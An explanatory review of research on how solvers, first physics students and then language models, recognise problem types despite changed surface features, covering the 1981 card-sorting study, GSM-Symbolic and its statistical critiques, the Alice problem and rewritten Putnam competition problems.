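# Surface features and the recognition of problem types in language models

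## Surface features, deep structure and problem types

Most textbook problems belong to a type, a class of problems that share a solution method because the same relations hold between their parts. Those relations are the problem's deep structure. Its surface features are details that don't affect the solution method, such as names, objects, cover story or notation. Psychologists have studied for decades how people learn to recognise problem types, often using physics problems. Computer scientists now study the same question in language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict how a text continues.

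In elementary mechanics, two problems can describe the same situation but be easiest to solve with different principles. For example, a man holds a rope that runs over a frictionless pulley to a lighter block, and he descends from rest at a height X to the ground. The tension in the rope can be found by applying Newton's second law (force equals mass times acceleration) to the man and then to the block. It is 2M₁M₂g/(M₁ + M₂), where M₁ is the man's mass, M₂ the block's and g the acceleration due to gravity. The man's speed v when he lands is easiest to find from conservation of energy. He loses more potential energy than the block gains, and the difference becomes kinetic energy: (M₁ − M₂)gX = ½(M₁ + M₂)v².

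Other problems look nothing alike but need the same idea. In one, a 2-kg block sits against a spring of stiffness 200 N/m, compressed by 15 cm. When released, the block slides 60 cm across a table and stops, and the task is to find the coefficient of friction. In another, a 4-kg block starts up a 30° ramp with 128 joules of kinetic energy and a friction coefficient of 0.3, and the task is to find how far it goes. Both can be solved by setting the initial energy equal to the work done against friction and, on the ramp, gravity. The coefficient is about 0.19 and the distance is about 4.3 metres.

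### The card-sorting study

All four problems come from *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), the study that made the distinction famous. The experts were eight advanced doctoral students in physics, and the novices were eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. The researchers typed 24 textbook problems on cards, three from each of eight chapters, and asked each person to group them by how similar their solutions were. Participants had no pencil or paper, so they could not solve the problems first. Each person then sorted the cards again, as a check on consistency, and explained the groups.

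Experts sorted the cards into 8.4 piles on average and novices into 8.6, and both groups closely reproduced their piles on the second round. The experts were slower on the first round, taking 45 seconds a card compared with 30 for the novices. The two groups put different cards together. All eight novices paired two problems about rotating disks, and seven of them paired two about blocks on ramps. Six of the eight experts put the spring problem with a ramp problem because conservation of energy solves both, and six paired two other dissimilar-looking problems under Newton's second law.

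The disk problems are better evidence than the ramp problems. *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (Mason and Singh, 2011) reprints what appear to be the same cards. In one disk problem, friction slows a flywheel, which calls for rotational kinematics. In the other, a girl throws a rock from the edge of a merry-go-round, which calls for conservation of angular momentum. That pairing is hard to explain by anything but appearance. The two ramp problems, though, can be solved with the same work-energy argument, so a physicist might well have paired them too.

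A follow-up by Chi and colleagues dealt with this weakness. They assembled 20 problems, including the man on the rope, in which objects such as springs, pulleys and ramps were roughly crossed with force, energy and momentum as the governing principle. A novice who had taken one mechanics course sorted the problems by object, while a physics professor sorted them by law and agreed with the designers on all but one. A fourth-year physics student used both criteria, with one pile for force problems with springs and another for force problems on ramps. However, only one person represented each level of expertise, and the professor had already spent considerable time thinking about how he would solve each problem.

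### Replications

Later work has kept the contrast but found it much less clear-cut. Mason and Singh gave 25 problems to whole classes to categorize, with 180 students in a calculus-based course and 223 in two algebra-based ones, and also tested 21 graduate students and seven faculty members. They counted a category as good if it rested on the physics principle. On the same set of problems, the calculus-based students put an average of 34.4% of problems in good categories, compared with 18.7% for an algebra-based class. The calculus-based students overlapped heavily with the graduate students, who were further from the faculty than from the calculus-based students. On this evidence, the "experts" of 1981 would fall somewhere in the middle of a spectrum.

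| Category that sorters used | Novices, Chi and colleagues | Experts, Chi and colleagues | Calculus-based students, Mason and Singh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclined planes | 4 of 8 | at most 1 of 8 | 18% |
| Pulleys | 3 of 8 | at most 1 of 8 | 2% |
| Springs | 6 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 30% |
| Newton's second law | at most 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 38% |
| Energy principles | at most 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 73% |
| Momentum principles | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 64% |

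The comparison is rough. Most of the original cards are lost, the newer set had fewer springs and pulleys, and the eight novices of 1981 were volunteers, who may not represent a whole class. Mason and Singh also treat labels missing from the older tables as never used, although those tables list only labels that at least two people used.

Their interviews raise a different worry, that the label a person gives a group of problems is imperfect evidence of what the person knows. One student had put a problem under "friction" because "force" seemed too vague to him, since so many problems can be solved with Newton's law.

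In *An empirical approach to interpreting card-sorting data*, Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer (2012) studied how 18 professors and 23 novices sorted 50 physics problems. The biggest difference between sorters was whether they made a few large piles or many small ones, which accounted for more of the variation than expertise did. They add that, going by an informal survey of colleagues, attempts to repeat the 1981 result fail more often than not, and that the failures stay unpublished.

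The choice of cards seems to matter most. Wolf and colleagues recount how the physics educator G. Henry Veldhuis tried four sets on 94 beginners, five intermediate students and 20 professors. Two sets resembled ordinary textbook selections, and he could draw no conclusion from them. In the other two, each card combined exactly one principle with one surface feature, such as conservation of momentum with a ramp. The professors sorted these cards by principle, while the novices' sorting was more complex than grouping by surface features alone. In a companion paper, *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* (2012), the Wolf group found that a surprisingly small number of carefully chosen problems can separate experts from novices. *Development of the Biology Card Sorting Task to Measure Conceptual Expertise* describes a similar test for biology, which contrasts sorting by type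 of organism with sorting by deeper features. It separated biology experts from novices well.

### Crossing surface with structure

If surface features and deep structure vary together, as they often do in a textbook chapter, it is unclear which of them a solver is responding to. Varying each while holding the other fixed separates them. This gives a two-by-two design, filled in below for the question about the tension in the man's rope.

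| | Same deep structure | Different deep structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Same surface** | The identical problem again | The same man and rope, but the question asks for his landing speed |
| **Different surface** | A bucket and a counterweight hang from a cable over a wheel; find the pull in the cable | A spinning skater draws in her arms; find her new speed of rotation |

The bucket problem is a structure-preserving variant, meaning that it has new surface features but the same deep structure. A solver who can handle the problem about the man and the rope but fails the bucket problem because it looks unfamiliar makes the error of missed recognition. Psychologists study the ability to avoid this error as analogical transfer. Mason and Singh saw a similar error among their students, who found it easier to classify a problem as work and energy when the question asked for "work" than when it asked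 for a speed.

The landing-speed problem is a structure-changing variant, meaning that it resembles a familiar problem but needs a different method or answer. Applying the familiar method anyway is an error called false recognition. Chi and colleagues deliberately included two such variants, momentum problems worded in terms of energy, and their novice classified both as conservation of energy problems.

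Surface features can also mislead experts. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts relied mostly on deep structure when judging whether two problems have similar solutions, but surface similarity clearly made their judgements worse. Mason and Singh cite an older study in which physics professors said that a pendulum has zero acceleration at its lowest point. A block bouncing on a spring, which the pendulum resembles, does have zero acceleration at the midpoint of its motion, but the pendulum moves along a curve and is still accelerating towards the pivot at its lowest point.

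Wu and Ismaili (2026), in *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models*, contrast two definitions of "the same structure". Herbert Simon and John Hayes called problems isomorphic when their successive situations match one to one. Physics teachers tend to require only that the same core principles solve both problems, since people reach the same answer in different ways. The man and the bucket are isomorphic in the strict sense, because the man corresponds to the heavier weight, the rope corresponds to the cable, and every line of the solution carries over. The spring and the ramp share only a principle. The strict sense is safer for testing language models, because a variant that needs an extra step is also harder.

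It is hard to write such variants without introducing errors. Wu and Ismaili had a system of language models produce 247 variants of 13 multiple-choice physics questions. By their own rating, 95% kept the physical content, but only 89% were solvable as written. In one flawed item, the distance to a signal was √65 (about 8.06) megametres, but the system rejected the option "8" as inexact and marked "none of the above" as correct. A solver who understood the structure of that problem could still be marked wrong for choosing "8".

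### Recognition, choice of method, execution

Solving a problem involves recognising its type, choosing a method that suits the type, and carrying the method out. In practice these steps overlap, but they can fail separately. Chi and colleagues asked people to think aloud about a problem in which a block falls from a height X on to a spring, and the task is to find the spring's maximum compression. An expert saw a case of energy conservation, with a state before and a state after, and set the energy at the top equal to the energy in the spring. A novice set the force of gravity, Mg, equal to the force of the spring, kx. The novice's algebra is correct, but the result, Mg/k, is the compression at which the block would eventually come to rest, and it leaves out the drop height. The novice failed to recognise the problem type, so more care with the equations would not have helped.

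Choosing a method is separate from recognizing the problem type, because several methods can solve the same type. A solver can also find the landing speed of the man on the rope by using Newton's second law to calculate his acceleration, and this choice doesn't mean the solver has misread the problem. A solver who recognizes the type and chooses a suitable method can still make errors in carrying it out, such as dropping a minus sign.

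A fall in accuracy on rewritten problems does not show which stage of solving failed. New numbers may make the arithmetic harder, and a longer story gives more chances to misread a quantity. Nor does a right answer prove that every stage succeeded, since a solver can guess or remember it. A later stage can also repair an earlier one. Professors who had put a problem in the wrong category corrected themselves when Mason and Singh asked them to reconsider it or to outline a solution. To locate a failure, a researcher has to test each stage separately, for instance by asking only for the problem type, or by supplying the method and seeing whether the solver can finish.

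### Measuring the loss

Suppose a language model solves 80 of 100 original problems and 70 of their rewritten versions. The accuracy drop, accuracy on the originals minus accuracy on the rewritten versions, is 10 percentage points. If the model solves 64 problems in both forms, it fails the rewritten versions of 16 of the 80 problems it originally solved, a loss rate of 20%. It also solves the rewritten versions of 6 problems whose originals it failed. The loss rate counts all 16 losses, while the accuracy drop subtracts the 6 gains from them.

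The loss rate also picks up noise, because language models usually choose each next word with some randomness and so can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Suppose a model always answers 100 of 200 yes-or-no problems correctly and guesses at random on the rest, whether or not they are reworded. It scores about 150 on both the originals and the variants, so its accuracy doesn't drop. But about 50 of its original successes were lucky guesses, and about 25 of those fail on the variants. Its loss rate is therefore about 25 out of 150, or roughly 17%, even though the rewording did no harm. If the model instead always failed the 100 problems it doesn't guess on, its loss rate would be about 50%, again with no drop in accuracy and no harm from the rewording.

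The proper baseline is therefore a rerun of the unchanged problems under the same settings. If the model with 80 correct answers gets 12 of them (15%) wrong on a rerun, then only 5 percentage points of its 20% loss rate can be attributed to the rewriting. A single rerun of so few problems is noisy, so several are better.

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, makes these results still harder to interpret. A contaminated model may recall an answer without recognising any structure. This inflates its score on the original problems and makes the drop on variants look like a failure of recognition when it is a failure of memory. Textbook classics are the most likely to be contaminated. *The Boiling-Frog Problem of Physics Education* (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort 60 exam questions in a task modelled on the 1981 study. The questions came from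 no textbook, which is partly why they are unlikely to have been in the training data in that form.

Results also depend on the kind of model. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding attempts that succeed), to write a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The extra reasoning can help it detect an error in its first classification, as the professors did when someone asked them to think again, but it also adds steps where the model can make errors in carrying out the solution.

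## Grade-school word problems with new names and numbers

The mildest variants of a word problem that preserve its structure change only the names and numbers, and a computer can generate thousands of them. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) created such variants from GSM8K, a popular collection of over 8,000 grade-school problems that need only the four operations of arithmetic. They also used the new versions to look for contamination.

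### From a problem to a template

In one GSM8K problem, Sophie gets out 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She has also bought a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The problem is to find how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. Mirzadeh and colleagues replaced the name, the relative and each number with a slot, listed the values each slot may take, and required the four toy counts to add up to the total. They also turned the worked solution into a template, so the correct answer can be calculated for every version. The table shows the original next to two invented versions that fit the published ranges.

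| | Original | First filling | Second filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and relative | Sophie, nephew | Maya, cousin | Leila, brother |
| Building blocks | 31 | 47 | 12 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 23 | 90 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 68 | 35 |
| Total | 62 | 250 | 300 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 112 | 163 |

The three problems are isomorphic in the strict sense.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 GSM8K questions and filled in each one 50 times, which gave them 50 tests with one version of every question in each. They checked ten fillings of each template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models got right. They gave the tests to 21 open language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and four models from OpenAI. Every model except two of OpenAI's always picked its most probable next word, so rerunning a question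 should give the same answer, and any change in the answer must come from the filling.

For six of the open models, Mirzadeh and colleagues give separate results for new names (of people, places, foods and currencies), new numbers, and both. Each figure is the average percentage of correct answers over the 50 tests, with the standard deviation between tests in brackets.

| Model | Original 100 | New names | New numbers | Both |
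|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 (2.0) | 83.1 (2.2) | 79.1 (3.0) |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 (2.1) | 75.5 (3.1) | 74.6 (2.9) |
| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 (1.7) | 89.0 (2.3) | 82.5 (2.9) |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 (1.8) | 83.7 (2.4) | 83.7 (2.6) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 (1.8) | 84.9 (2.4) | 82.1 (3.4) |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 (1.3) | 77.3 (2.0) | 74.0 (3.5) |

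New names alone did not lower scores on average. Five of the six models scored slightly higher with them, and the sixth lost 0.6 points. New numbers lowered the scores of four models by 2.7 to 5.3 points. With both changes, five models lost 5.3 to 7.9 points, while Llama3-8b-instruct did no worse than before. The strongest models lost little. GPT-4o, for example, went from 95.0% to 94.9%.

The result for names is weaker evidence of recognition than it looks, because renaming Sophie leaves the answer at 14, and a model that had memorised the answer would still get it right. With new numbers, a memorised answer would be wrong, but the arithmetic also changes. The results for Phi-3-medium are harder to explain, since neither change alone lowered its score, but the two together lowered it by 6.5 points.

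Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing solution steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. They based this partly on the lower averages and partly on how much each model's score varied between tests. Gemma2-9b's best and worst scores on the 50 tests were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's were about 15 apart. In their view, the scores of a grade-school student who understood the mathematics wouldn't vary this much.

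### How much of the spread is chance

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) objected that we should expect a spread of this size. If a model answers each question correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct answers on a 100-question test follows a binomial distribution with a standard deviation of √(100 × p × (1 − p)).

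In the published results, all 25 models varied less from test to test than the coin model predicts. Gemma2-9b-it averaged 79.1% with both changes, so the formula gives a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.791 × 0.209), or about 4.1 points, while the observed figure is 3.0. For GPT-4o, the formula gives 2.2 and the observed figure is 1.9. The gap between the best and worst scores is also unsurprising, because the highest and lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, which would be 18 points for Gemma2-9b-it.

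The observed spread is smaller because some questions are easier than others. If a model has its own chance of success pₜ on each template, with an average of p, the variance is

Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ) = 100 × p(1 − p) − Σ (pₜ − p)².

The last term subtracts more when the templates differ more in difficulty. A model that always solves some templates and always fails the others would have no spread. Gemma2-9b-it is far from that extreme. Its results match those of a model that always solves 61 templates, always fails 3 and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 36, which would average 79% with a standard deviation of 3.0. Many other patterns would also fit, but all of them include a good number of templates that the model solves with some fillings and fails with others.

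The objection is right that the spread adds little to the average, but that doesn't mean the models are consistent. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that a coin is the wrong model for an ideal reasoner, which should solve either every renamed copy of a question or none, depending on whether it understands the question. The results with new names support this narrower point. Gemma2-9b-it's standard deviation of 2.0 is what about 16 questions answered by coin toss would produce, and changing the names doesn't change the arithmetic. Names therefore seem to affect which questions this model gets right, even though its gains and losses roughly cancel out.

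The coin model also fits less well when the problems get longer. Mirzadeh and colleagues added one or two conditions to problems, such as a further price cut in a problem about phone call costs, and found that the spread of scores widened. Ivanova and colleagues answered that the spread has to widen as accuracy falls towards 50%. But with two extra conditions, the standard deviation was 6.0 for Gemma2-9b-it and 6.3 for Phi-3.5-mini, while the coin model gives 4.9 and 5.0 for tests of 100 questions. Either errors clustered within tests or these tests had fewer than 100 questions.

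### Whether the average really fell

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the fall in accuracy by checking whether each model's 50 new scores centred on its original one, and for most of the models they examined, the scores clearly did not. However, this test treats the original score as exact, when it is only an estimate. Gemma2-9b-it's original score of 87 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 92%, and its new average of 79.1% falls just inside that range. When Ivanova and colleagues allowed for this uncertainty, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better.

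Two of those four results may come from an error in the published table. Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version have the same average (25.6%) and standard deviation on the new versions of the problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama3-8b also share an average and standard deviation. Someone seems to have copied figures from one row to the other, which would explain Gemma-7b's apparent sharp drop and Llama3-8b's apparent improvement.

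The test that Ivanova and colleagues used is also crude, because it treats the original questions and the new versions as unrelated samples. Each original shares a template with 50 variants, and a hard template lowers both scores. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and analyzed the results with a statistical model that gives each template its own baseline difficulty. They found a significant effect in eight. Chance alone would produce about one at the usual 5% threshold, so some models probably did get worse, but most showed no reliable change.

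### Whether the variants are the same problem

Even a real fall in accuracy doesn't have to mean that models failed to recognize the problem type, because many of the variants contain larger numbers. In Sophie's template, the total is at least 100 and the answer at least 85. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that this excludes the original problem, which has a total of 62 and an answer of 14. They suggested ranges of 10 to 100 for the total and 4 to 40 for the answer, which are also more plausible for a tube of bouncy balls. Długosz and colleagues compared the whole numbers in the two sets of questions and found a clear shift towards larger values in the variants, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that their ranges stayed close to the original ones.

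To measure this load, Długosz and colleagues took the base-10 logarithm of every whole number written in digits in a question and added up the logarithms. Sophie's problem scores about 5.1, and the first filling in the table above scores about 7.3. Once they adjusted for this measure, the effect of the new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

Długosz and colleagues also had the eight models write a short computer program for each problem, so that a computer did the arithmetic. The size of the numbers then stopped mattering. For Microsoft's Phi-2, the effect of the new versions disappeared as well, though that effect had persisted through two changes in the format of the worked examples. This suggests that Phi-2's difficulty was poor arithmetic rather than a failure to recognize the type of problem. Two other models, Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, were by contrast hardly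 affected by large numbers, and they did worse on the new versions only when the prompt had its original format. The researchers could find no explanation for this except that the two models were repeating learned patterns, although they grant that sensitivity to formatting could produce a similar result.

The share of the fall in accuracy that comes from arithmetic seems to differ between models. Ivanova and colleagues measured how well two models add numbers of various lengths and applied the results to Sophie's template. By that estimate, Phi-3.5-mini would get all three of the template's additions and subtractions right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% with the smaller ones. If other templates are like this one, that 4.5-point gap accounts for most of the 5.9 points the model lost. For Llama3-8b-instruct, the gap is under one point.

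Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's written solutions and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. Over a solution with four equations, this difference would lower accuracy by only about two points, but the model's accuracy fell by 7.9 points. Arithmetic errors therefore can't explain the whole drop, although larger numbers may lower accuracy in other ways.

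An added clause can change a problem more than its writer intended. Mirzadeh and colleagues also inserted remarks that shouldn't affect the answer, such as that five of the kiwis Oliver picked were smaller than average, and accuracy fell by between 17.5 points (o1-preview) and 65.7 points (Phi-3-mini). An informal re-run from March 2026, reported in a forum post, tested GPT-4o and two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on 1,000 of the template questions. The original clauses were not public, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. With all 945 usable clauses, accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5, acting as an auditor, classified only 117 of the clauses as truly irrelevant, and on those no model's accuracy drop differed significantly from zero. However, 117 questions are too few to reliably detect a drop of three or four points. A second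 auditor, Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses where GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and their agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.32, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), although the drops disappeared with either selection. Both auditors were language models, so they may have rejected the very clauses that mislead language models. One rejected clause mentioned last month's sale price, which most people would ignore if the question also gave the current one.

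A variant is evidence about recognition only if it poses the same problem at the same difficulty, and whoever makes the variant has to show this. A template can have a correct solution for every filling and still make the arithmetic harder, as Sophie's does. One useful check is whether the original numbers fall inside the new ranges. It also helps to count arithmetic slips separately from wrong set-ups, as the program-writing prompts do in effect. Where wording changes, people should also solve a sample of the variants without seeing the originals, to catch errors like those in Wu and Ismaili's physics variants.

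### The Alice problem

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) uses a problem named after *Alice in Wonderland*. Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters Alice's brother has. If all the children share parents, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. It is easy to leave her out and answer M. Nezhurina and colleagues made four versions by changing only N and M, and avoided large numbers by keeping both at seven or below. They gave each version to each model at least 30 times, with several instructions about how to answer.

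Most conventional models did badly. GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, while every other model stayed below 40% and many scored zero. Scores also differed widely between versions. In 60 attempts at each, GPT-4 was almost always right on one version and almost always wrong on another. A model with an even chance of success on each attempt would score between about 37% and 63% in 95% of such runs, so the coin model that explains the spread in GSM-Symbolic can't explain this one.

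Even with small numbers, a model might misread the sentence, mishandle family relations or fail to count Alice as a girl. Nezhurina and colleagues therefore wrote three control problems that keep the opening sentence but change the question. The table shows all four questions for a family in which Alice has four brothers and two sisters.

| Question | Answer | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | 3 | Seeing that all the girls, Alice included, are his sisters |
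| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | 4 | Knowing that the sisters share the same brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | 6 | Adding brothers and sisters |
| How many girls are there in total? | 3 | Counting Alice as a girl and adding her |

Models that scored near zero on the Alice problem did well on all three controls, and most of the differences between versions disappeared. The control about the number of girls is the most informative because it has the same answer as the Alice problem, M + 1, reached by the same addition. A model that passes it can read the sentence, identify Alice as a girl and add one. The only other step in the Alice problem is to consider the family from the brother's point of view.

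Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise the same structure in each version. A narrower reading is that the models can't reliably reason from the brother's point of view, and that particular numbers make one answer or the other more likely. On either reading, success depends on numbers that should make no difference to the method. GPT-4o is among the models affected, although it lost almost no accuracy when Mirzadeh and colleagues changed both names and numbers. A smaller concern is that some weaker models reached the right number by wrong reasoning, but Nezhurina and colleagues found these cases by hand and corrected for them.

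#### Contamination and reasoning models

The Alice problem may have become a less reliable test once it was published. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out a month later, in June 2024, answered all four versions correctly nearly every time. It did equally well when Bob replaced Alice, but its accuracy fell sharply on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the published problem was in its training data. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples made from the Alice template, and its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most of the original versions, but it still did poorly on the one with both Alice and Bob. The experiment shows that leaked examples could produce this pattern, but not that they did in Claude's case. A month is also a short time for a new problem to get into a model's training data.

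For reasoning models, the researchers therefore replaced the original problem with less exposed ones. The simplest, which has six versions, changes brothers and sisters to male and female friends, adds a sentence to remove ambiguity, and keeps the answer at M + 1. The table compares average accuracy on this problem with scores on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students.

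| Reasoning model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Llama-70B | 70.0% | 53.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |

Reasoning training clearly helped. Averaged over the friends problem and two harder related problems, the largest conventional models scored below 20%, most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's o3-mini and o1-preview scored above 70%. But most of the reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, still did much better with some numbers than with others. Only o3-mini's and o1-preview's scores varied little. Nezhurina and colleagues couldn't rule out contamination for these two models because OpenAI doesn't disclose their training data.

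The last row of the table is the strangest. A model that solves nearly three quarters of a hard competition can surely add one to a small number, so a score this close to zero suggests that it misreads the question in the same way every time. A different wording might raise the score, so this result is weaker evidence about recognition than the swings between versions. Versions that differ only in their numbers have exactly the same structure. The friends problem and the original are very similar but not identical in structure, so a difference between their scores could come from the wording or from the added sentence. Nezhurina and colleagues also acknowledge that their variations are not very diverse. All their problems concern who belongs to which group of siblings, friends or colleagues, and the same models may be more consistent on other types of problem.

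## Competition mathematics with renamed variables and changed settings

A rewriter can change university-level competition problems more thoroughly than grade-school word problems, by renaming every symbol or moving the whole argument to a different mathematical setting. The best-known source of such problems is the William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition, an annual contest for undergraduates in North America. Its problems and solutions have been in print for decades, so contamination of training data is a serious worry.

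The first version of *Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati et al., 2024) used programs to change the variables and constants in 52 Putnam problems. OpenAI's o1-preview, the best model tested, solved about 42% of the full set of original problems, and its accuracy was around 30% lower on the altered problems than on their originals. Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025) later enlarged the set to 522 problems, with altered versions of 100. One of those 100 problems asks how many points with coordinates from 0 to 2011 can't be the end of a "growing spiral", a path that follows certain rules. The altered version renames the points and replaces 2011 with 4680. The answer for a limit of N is 5N − 2, so it changes from 10,053 to 23,398, but the method of solution stays the same.

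Gulati and colleagues gave a model extra training to imitate contamination and tested it before and after. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the original problems but only from 12% to 33% on the altered versions. Leaked problems can therefore produce a very large gap, although this model's gap was already 11 points before the extra training. Some of the improvement on the altered versions could also come from recall, because 63 of the 100 change only the variable names and wording and so have the same answer as the original.

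### Five rewrites of every problem

*An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (Hao, Wan and Zhai, 2025) uses a test set called PutnamGAP, which contains all 1,051 Putnam competition problems from 1938 to 2024 and five rewrites of each. Four of these only rename variables, using names that are helpful, unrelated to the problem, misleading or garbled. The fifth, called a kernel rewrite, changes the setting and the answer but is meant to keep the plan of the proof.

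In a problem from 1938, a buoy consists of a cylinder with a cone at each end, and each cone is as high as the cylinder. The task is to find the shape with the greatest volume for a given surface area. The table shows the variable names the reference solution uses in each version.

| Version | Radius | Height of cylinder | Volume | Surface area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | r | h | V | S |
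| Helpful names | radius | altitude | volume | surfacearea |
| Unrelated names | monument | daybreak | calendar | landscape |
| Misleading names | perimeterlength | depthvalue | surfacearea | corevolume |
| Garbled names | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd | mnbvcxza | asdfghjk |

The misleading version calls the volume "surfacearea" and the surface area "corevolume". But the question itself doesn't name any variables, so all four renamed questions are word for word the same as the original. A model that gets the buoy right in one version and wrong in another is giving different answers to the same question. Renaming does change a question that contains symbols. For example, the curve y² = x³ might become monument² = calendar³.

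The surface area of the original buoy is S = 2πrh + 2πr√(h² + r²) and its volume is V = (5/3)πr²h. Isolating the square root and squaring both sides cancels the h² terms and gives h = (S² − 4π²r⁴)/(4πrS). Substituting this into the volume and setting the derivative to zero gives r⁴ = S²/(20π²), so a height-to-radius ratio of 2/√5, or about 0.89, maximizes the volume for a given surface area.

The kernel rewrite describes a float with a single cone on top, half as high as the cylinder, and includes the flat bottom in the painted surface. Now S = 2πrh + πr√(r² + h²/4) + πr² and V = (7/6)πr²h. The plan still works: write down the area and volume, use the fixed area to eliminate a variable, differentiate, check the endpoints and state the ratio. But the h² terms no longer cancel, and the best ratio k = h/r is about 1.55, the root of 15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0.

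The two buoys therefore belong to the same problem type in the looser sense that physics teachers use, but they aren't strictly isomorphic, because the lines of algebra don't match. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that the rewrite preserves only the high-level plan. This makes kernel rewrites harder to interpret than renamings, since a model may fail because the algebra is harder, not because it missed the problem type.

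Some kernel rewrites can be solved by the same method as the original problem, with almost exactly the same amount of work. In a trial on problems from outside the Putnam competition, the same procedure started from the problem of finding the smallest positive n for which 617n and 943n leave the same remainder when divided by 18. Subtracting shows that 326n must be a multiple of 18, which reduces to 2n being a multiple of 18, so the answer is 9. The rewrite uses 73n, 293n and division by 24. Here 220n must be a multiple of 24, which reduces to 4n being a multiple of 24, so the answer is 6.

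### Making a kernel rewrite

Language models write the kernel rewrites in five stages. They first break the official solution into claims and record which claims follow from which. They then give each step a general label that doesn't mention the particular formulas. Next they choose a replacement for one of the starting objects and carry it through the later steps, following the labels. Finally, they turn the new result back into a question.

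Hao and colleagues illustrate this with the inequality a + b ≥ 2√(ab), which holds for non-negative numbers. Replacing b with b + c gives a new inequality with the same proof.

| Label of the step | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| A square is never negative | (√a − √b)² ≥ 0 | (√a − √(b + c))² ≥ 0 |
| Expand the square | a − 2√(ab) + b ≥ 0 | a − 2√(ab + ac) + b + c ≥ 0 |
| Move terms | a + b ≥ 2√(ab) | a + b + c ≥ 2√(ab + ac) |

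Five copies of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then judge each rewrite and its proof. A rewrite passes when all five accept it in two consecutive rounds. If any copy rejects it, o3 proposes a repair and the judging starts again, for up to 15 rounds. Of the 1,051 rewrites, 64 needed repair, and all eventually passed. People were to check a tenth of the accepted rewrites.

According to Hao and colleagues, the chance that a flawed rewrite passes is below one in ten billion. They estimate that each judge has a 4% chance of accepting a flawed rewrite, so the chance of ten wrong votes in a row is 0.04¹⁰, and there are at most 14 pairs of rounds in which this could happen. The calculation assumes that the judges err independently, but copies of one model are likely to miss the same flaws. The 4% is also doubtful because it comes from an audit of 25 rejected rewrites that found one wrong decision. That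 is evidence of how often the judges reject good rewrites, not how often they accept flawed ones.

### Scores and relative losses

Hao and colleagues gave each problem once to each of 18 models. About three quarters of the problems ask for a proof. A language model graded the solutions against a reference, with instructions to fail a proof for any gap in the argument but to judge a calculation mainly by its final answer. The table shows a strong, a middling and a weaker model, all released in 2025.

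| Model | Original | Garbled names | Kernel rewrite | Drop with garbled names | Drop with kernel rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 78.4% | 72.9% | 63.5% | 5.5 points | 14.9 points |
| o3 (OpenAI) | 51.5% | 46.8% | 38.6% | 4.7 points | 12.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 26.5% | 21.4% | 13.8% | 5.1 points | 12.7 points |

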